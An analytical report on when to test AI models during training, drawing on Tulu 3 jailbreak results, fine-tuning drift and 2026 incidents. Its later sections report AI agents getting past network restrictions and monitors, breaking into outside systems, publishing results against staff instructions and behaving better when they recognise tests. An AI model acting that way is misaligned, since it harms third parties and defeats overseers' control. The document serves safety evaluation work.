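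Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation overfitted to examples that included few attacks, and that reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers without rewarding careful refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't train new versions to test them.

Safety training doesn't necessarily make a model more robust to every attack either. The same researchers compared a Qwen model with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and JailBroken's from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested that stage with PAIR alone would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in GCG's success rate.

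### Changes outside the task

Training on a task unrelated to safety can also change a model's behaviour. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four finished assistants, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to do better at mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and willingness to accept shutdown.

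Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. Four models and 15 aspects give 60 comparisons for each method. With supervised fine-tuning, 18 scores clearly shifted and 32 stayed within five points of the starting model, according to a statistical test. With reinforcement learning, three clearly shifted and 47 stayed within five points. The other 10 for each method were too uncertain to classify.

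Supervised fine-tuning improved 28 of the 60 scores and worsened 30, so an average would have shown almost no change. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. This variation is a good reason to repeat all the early tests after task training, or at least those for the behaviours that matter most, rather than rely on an overall score.

The damage also began early. One model's score for following precise instructions, such as how to format an answer, had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested and by 11.8 at the last. Sycophancy sometimes increased and then partly declined, although the model's internal activations kept moving away from where they started. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping training early is unlikely to prevent the drift, because much of it appears by the time the model has learned the task.

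A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked better. On a finer breakdown of the scores for two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty tested. That fits Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where a strong penalty of this kind kept an honest model honest. But the penalty limits all change, so it also reduces accidental improvements.

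The small effect of reinforcement learning here doesn't fit easily with the Tulu 3 results, where JailBroken's success rate rose by 23 points during that stage. One difference is that Elcock and colleagues trained finished assistants on a single task with answers that a program could check, whereas Tulu 3 was still partway through its own training. They also warn that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently preserve good behaviour. It can still produce sycophancy, deception or broader misalignment if the model can earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, which is called reward hacking. They cite, among other work, a 2025 paper on reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The type of training stage is therefore a poor guide to how robustness will change, since supervised fine-tuning made Tulu 3 much harder to attack but caused most of the drift in Elcock's experiments.

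### Rejecting a bad recipe

An early score can be enough to reject a recipe (a combination of data, starting model and training settings) even if the score doesn't carry over to the final model. Early scores are most useful for this when later training is unlikely to correct the fault. For example, more training on the same X-rays would probably not have stopped Maleki and colleagues' pneumonia classifier from distinguishing children from adults. Early scores are least useful for judging abilities that a later stage is supposed to add, such as refusing harmful requests.

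The reversal in Hwang and colleagues' experiments suggests that developers could get a better early test of starting models by fine-tuning each one briefly on the intended data before scoring its robustness. The two models whose robustness collapsed lost much of it early in a ten-epoch run, so an epoch or two would probably have been enough to reveal the drop. This takes more computation than testing the untouched models, but far less than fine-tuning all of them to the end.

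However, a short trial has to be long enough to reach the decline. On Caltech256, robustness under attack peaked at step 400, so a trial that ended there would have missed the decline. A developer who scores several checkpoints within the trial can see whether robustness is still rising or has begun to fall.

### Finding the stage that did the damage

A final test of Tulu 3 would show that JailBroken succeeds on 90% of requests, but not where the problem arose. Subtracting each row of the results from the next one gives a first answer:

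| Stage | Change under GCG | Change under PAIR | Change under JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | +21 points | +33 points | +17 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +2 points | +4 points | +23 points |

Preference optimisation caused nearly all the loss of robustness under the GCG and PAIR attacks, while reinforcement learning caused more of it under JailBroken. A developer worried mainly about PAIR would start by changing the preference data, because redoing only the reinforcement learning would probably achieve little.

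Such a comparison shows when robustness fell, but not why. Reinforcement learning might have been harmless if it had started from a different checkpoint. To find the cause, the developer has to rerun the suspected stage with one thing changed and attack the resulting model again.

Testing behaviour at many checkpoints is slow, and Elcock and colleagues describe a possible shortcut. For a concept such as refusal, they took pairs of similar examples with opposite behaviour and recorded the model's activations on each. They then compared the distance between the two groups' averages, $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$, before and after training:

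$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{pos}}-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{pos}}-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert_{\text{before}}} .$$

A ratio below 1 means that the model now separates the two kinds of behaviour less sharply. Across the checkpoints, changes in this ratio tracked changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 for the seven concepts examined. The activations come from just before the model starts to answer, so the measurement needs no written answers. However, the correlation was negative for some concepts, so a developer can use the ratio to decide when to run a proper test, but not as a substitute for one.

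A stage-by-stage comparison can also locate only the faults that someone thought to test for. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic looked for the origin of the misbehaviour and couldn't identify a single root cause. Its audits before release hadn't detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits. A developer who has saved earlier checkpoints can run a new test like this on all of them, so they are worth keeping even when every current test looks fine.

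### Going back to a checkpoint, or part of the way

If a training stage reduces robustness, the developer can redo that stage from a saved checkpoint without repeating the earlier ones. Tulu 3's developers, for example, could have tried to recover the lost robustness by returning to the version from supervised fine-tuning and using different preference data.

The developer can also go only part of the way back, by averaging the parameters of the older and newer models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, developed this for CLIP, the model trained on images and their captions. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ for those afterwards, the averaged model has

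$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. On shifted versions of ImageNet, this was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods, and it kept or improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet itself. In effect, it achieved for CLIP what Andreassen and colleagues had failed to achieve by changing the fine-tuning data.

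In Hwang and colleagues' results, averaging turned the ImageNet-21K model's loss of 5.5 points into a gain of 1.7, but the LAION-2B model still lost 21.6 points. Training only the last layer protected that model far better, though this usually gives lower accuracy on the new task. Averaging also requires the developer to choose $\alpha$, and choosing it well requires some shifted validation data.

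### Why the most robust checkpoint may be the wrong one to release

Robustness often peaks before a model performs its task well. When the effective robustness of an image model peaks early, the finished model is still the better choice, because it scores higher on both familiar and shifted photographs. The earlier checkpoint's only advantage is a smaller gap between the two scores, which is no benefit when both are low.

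If a model may be attacked, choosing a checkpoint means trading accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on attacked ones, and the better choice depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the Caltech256 model gets 80% of ordinary images and 25% of attacked images right at step 400, compared with 90% and 10% at the end of training. If all errors count equally, the earlier checkpoint makes fewer errors only when more than 40% of images are attacked. If an error on an attacked image counts ten times as much, the earlier checkpoint is better when more than about 6% are attacked. But both checkpoints fail on at least three quarters of attacked images, so neither is fit for use where attacks are likely, and adversarial training would help more than choosing an earlier checkpoint.

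A language model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3 only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Irpan and colleagues found that their most jailbreak-resistant version of Gemini also refused many harmless requests. Before going back to the version of Tulu 3 from supervised fine-tuning, a developer would need to know how often it refuses harmless requests and how much less capable it is than the final model, since the later stages were meant to improve the model's answers.

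The highest robustness score among many checkpoints is also partly luck, and the peak may come at a different point in training for each attack. A developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint, or averages two, has to attack the resulting model again before release. An averaged model has parameters that no earlier test covered.

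## Can the testing of a language model wait until training ends?

Testing can't wait until training ends if the model uses tools. An agent in training already runs code and may reach other people's computers, and staff may work with it for weeks before release, so it can do damage before a final test takes place. Developers therefore need early checks, even though they may learn little from them about the finished model.

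### Damage before release

A half-trained X-ray classifier only writes numbers to a log. If it misses every case of pneumonia in the validation set, no patient is harmed and the developer can delete it. A language model trained as an agent, however, learns by attempting tasks in which it runs programs, searches for information and edits files, mostly with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that a model at this point may not have completed its safety and alignment training.

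This gives early checks a different purpose. When a developer is choosing the candidate that will be best after release, a score that later training makes obsolete is of little use. To prevent harm, the developer needs to know whether the current checkpoint can safely continue with the access it has now. It doesn't matter for that decision that Tulu 3 became easier to attack two stages later, because the checkpoint being tested is the one that is acting. Selecting a model that scored well by chance is also less of a concern when there is only one model to stop or continue. But a missed failure is more serious, because a fresh test can't undo a break-in.

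Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. Suppose an agent tries to get past its restrictions in one of every 100,000 attempts at a task. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of showing this at least once, while a training run of a million attempts will contain about ten cases. If the test finds no cases, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 cases in the training run. The developer therefore also has to monitor training and test whether the restrictions hold when a model tries to get past them.

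In early July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rule requiring testing only before release would not have applied to that model.

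Meta was affected as well as OpenAI. In August, it disclosed that a model still in development had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

### What staff use revealed

OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods and gave some staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

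In one case, staff told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour finding a way around its network restrictions, then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. In another case, the model got past an automatic check through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own.

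Both are failures of robustness in the sense used so far. The model's respect for its limits should stay stable, and the length of the task is what changes. Even a small, constant risk adds up. If a model has a 0.1% chance of crossing a limit in any hour, a one-hour test will almost never show it, but over a job of 100 hours the chance is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 9.5\%.$$

A real model could do worse than that, because it can learn from each blocked attempt. OpenAI also found that its models retained their instructions less well on long tasks.

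OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

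The replay is weak evidence about new failures because it covers only failures that OpenAI already knew about and had designed the safeguards to catch. The weeks of further use are better evidence, but only for a limited group of users.

The tests that missed the problem were the ones meant to decide whether the model was fit for deployment. Running the same tests later would not have helped, so this episode is not a reason to delay testing. Limited use by staff revealed the failures, and it did fairly little harm because few people had access, a monitor was running and OpenAI could withdraw the model.

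### The pauses of August and September

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behave, so early results determine whether the larger run goes ahead. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all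 of training", which is close to the view that models should be tested at every stage.

The monitoring starts with detectors that read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

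On 20 September, an agent training on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this training, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk was acceptable. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admits that the argument assumed the model had no access to the live internet. After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again. The pause ended on 1 October. Condon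 (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to pause again.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what it did. A penalty comes only after the model has acted, so even a well-designed reward can't prevent the first attempt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The September incident supports that caution. The company had documented the assumption that mattered, but it was false, and only attacking the system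 could have shown this beforehand.

### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
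| Staff use | Real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own tasks | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps its models isolated and tests that isolation by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and others replay records of the company's earlier internal coding work.

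More evaluations follow before release, including automated attacks that recheck robustness. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use. So there is still a final test, but a model reaches it only after passing an earlier review, and with a record of its behaviour during staff use.

The rules also cover how fast OpenAI can stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In September, though, most of the delay came before that decision. Another rule probably matters more here. The system now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

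### When company policies and EU law require evaluation

Most company policies on dangerous AI abilities set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stricter safeguards become necessary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted nine policies with such thresholds in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies and the EU's rules differ on when a developer has to evaluate a model. Companies revise their policies often, so the table gives the version each entry refers to.

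| Document | Version or date | When evaluation or safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3, February 2026 | Published risk reports every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3, September 2025 | Safety review before release once a model reaches a critical capability level, and before large internal deployments if the model could greatly speed up AI research |
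| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, and a full risk assessment before release |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Adversarial testing, at no fixed stage |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Start date depends on the type of system | Robustness throughout the system's life, with no fixed date for tests |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. A developer can follow that rule only by measuring a model's abilities before training ends. OpenAI first had to apply the rule in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level. By then the company had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

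The timing in Anthropic's policy depends more on the calendar than on the stage of training. A regular report can cover models that only staff use, but a risky training run could begin and end between two reports. Google DeepMind's rule covers internal use only for particular abilities.

The Code of Practice is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, the points chosen for lighter tests can depend on how much computing is used for training, the stage of development or who has access to the model. This fits well with the argument for testing throughout training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law, is narrower. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will circumvent human oversight.

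Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. Providers must also assess risks from the models' development, release and use. The Act doesn't set an order for this work, although its preamble stresses evaluation before a model first goes on the market. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release, apart from tests in real-world conditions, so how far Article 55 binds providers during training is less clear than the mention of development suggests.

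Article 15 concerns high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices, so it is the rule more likely to apply to an X-ray classifier. Article 9 requires developers to test such systems during development as appropriate, and in any event before release, against measures and thresholds defined in advance. This resembles EASA's approach of setting the pass mark before training. Under the Act's original schedule, these duties would apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

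In practice, testing has been weakest before staff start using a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company answered that outside experts had finished testing for scheming, situational awareness and hacking before broad internal use. Another answered that its outside tests came after broad internal use, so its staff were the first people outside the development team to find out how the model behaved.

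### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of a late test is that the model may recognise it as a test and behave well, then behave differently in use. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of gaps between agents' behaviour in safety evaluations and in real use, and of how those gaps relate to the models' interpretation of an evaluation's purpose.

A model might also mistake a real target for part of a test and attack it. That would be especially dangerous at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking abilities with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026 and found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

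In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). An attack during a test doesn't by itself show whether the model knew its target was real.

A better score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model attacks less often in the same test, but its output mentions more often that it is being tested. The model may have become safer, it may behave better when a situation looks like a test, or both. The attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

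Some arithmetic shows how much this can weaken a test. Take the test from MacDermott's example, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, and suppose that half of all candidates are aligned. A model that passes then has a 90% chance of being aligned. Now suppose that misaligned models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do. Their pass rate rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to

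$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.55}\approx 62\%.$$

There is little evidence on whether recognising a test distorts the results less at earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content grew stronger during post-training, which suggests that earlier versions noticed less. But that doesn't show that their test results are a better guide to how they behave in use. An early checkpoint may also fail to recognise a test because it is less capable, in which case it may be too weak to show the dangerous behaviour as well.

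Making tests more realistic looks like a better remedy than running them earlier. AI Brief (2026) describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, which uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release and makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being evaluated. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if it predicted ten cases per 100,000 conversations, the true figure would typically be about seven to fifteen. That is accurate enough to be useful for common behaviour. But past conversations can't contain the week-long tasks that only the new model can attempt, and OpenAI's July failures came from such tasks.

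### The case for waiting

Early checks are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's use takes about 20% as much computing as the use itself, and says that its new security requirements were very costly and caused delays. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. A smaller developer might have to choose between monitoring its training and paying for a thorough final test.

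Early results can also mislead. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers several snapshots of its o1 model, taken at different stages of training and with different safeguards. As with Tulu 3, later training could have changed the results. Results from AISI's July test don't apply directly to the version of Mythos 5 that ordinary users get either, because the institute had turned off safeguards that those users would have. Only a test of the released version, with its filters, instructions and tools in place, measures what customers will get.

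A more awkward objection is that testing can itself cause the harm. The Hugging Face break-in, the Meta incident and AISI's incident all happened during evaluations, so running more evaluations creates more chances for something to go wrong. Better isolation reduces that danger, but it also makes the environment less realistic, and a capable model may find it easier to recognise as a test.

These are good reasons to limit the resources early checks use, contain them well, and repeat the important ones before release. They are weaker reasons to wait, because a final test cannot prevent anything the model has already done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and were building on it.
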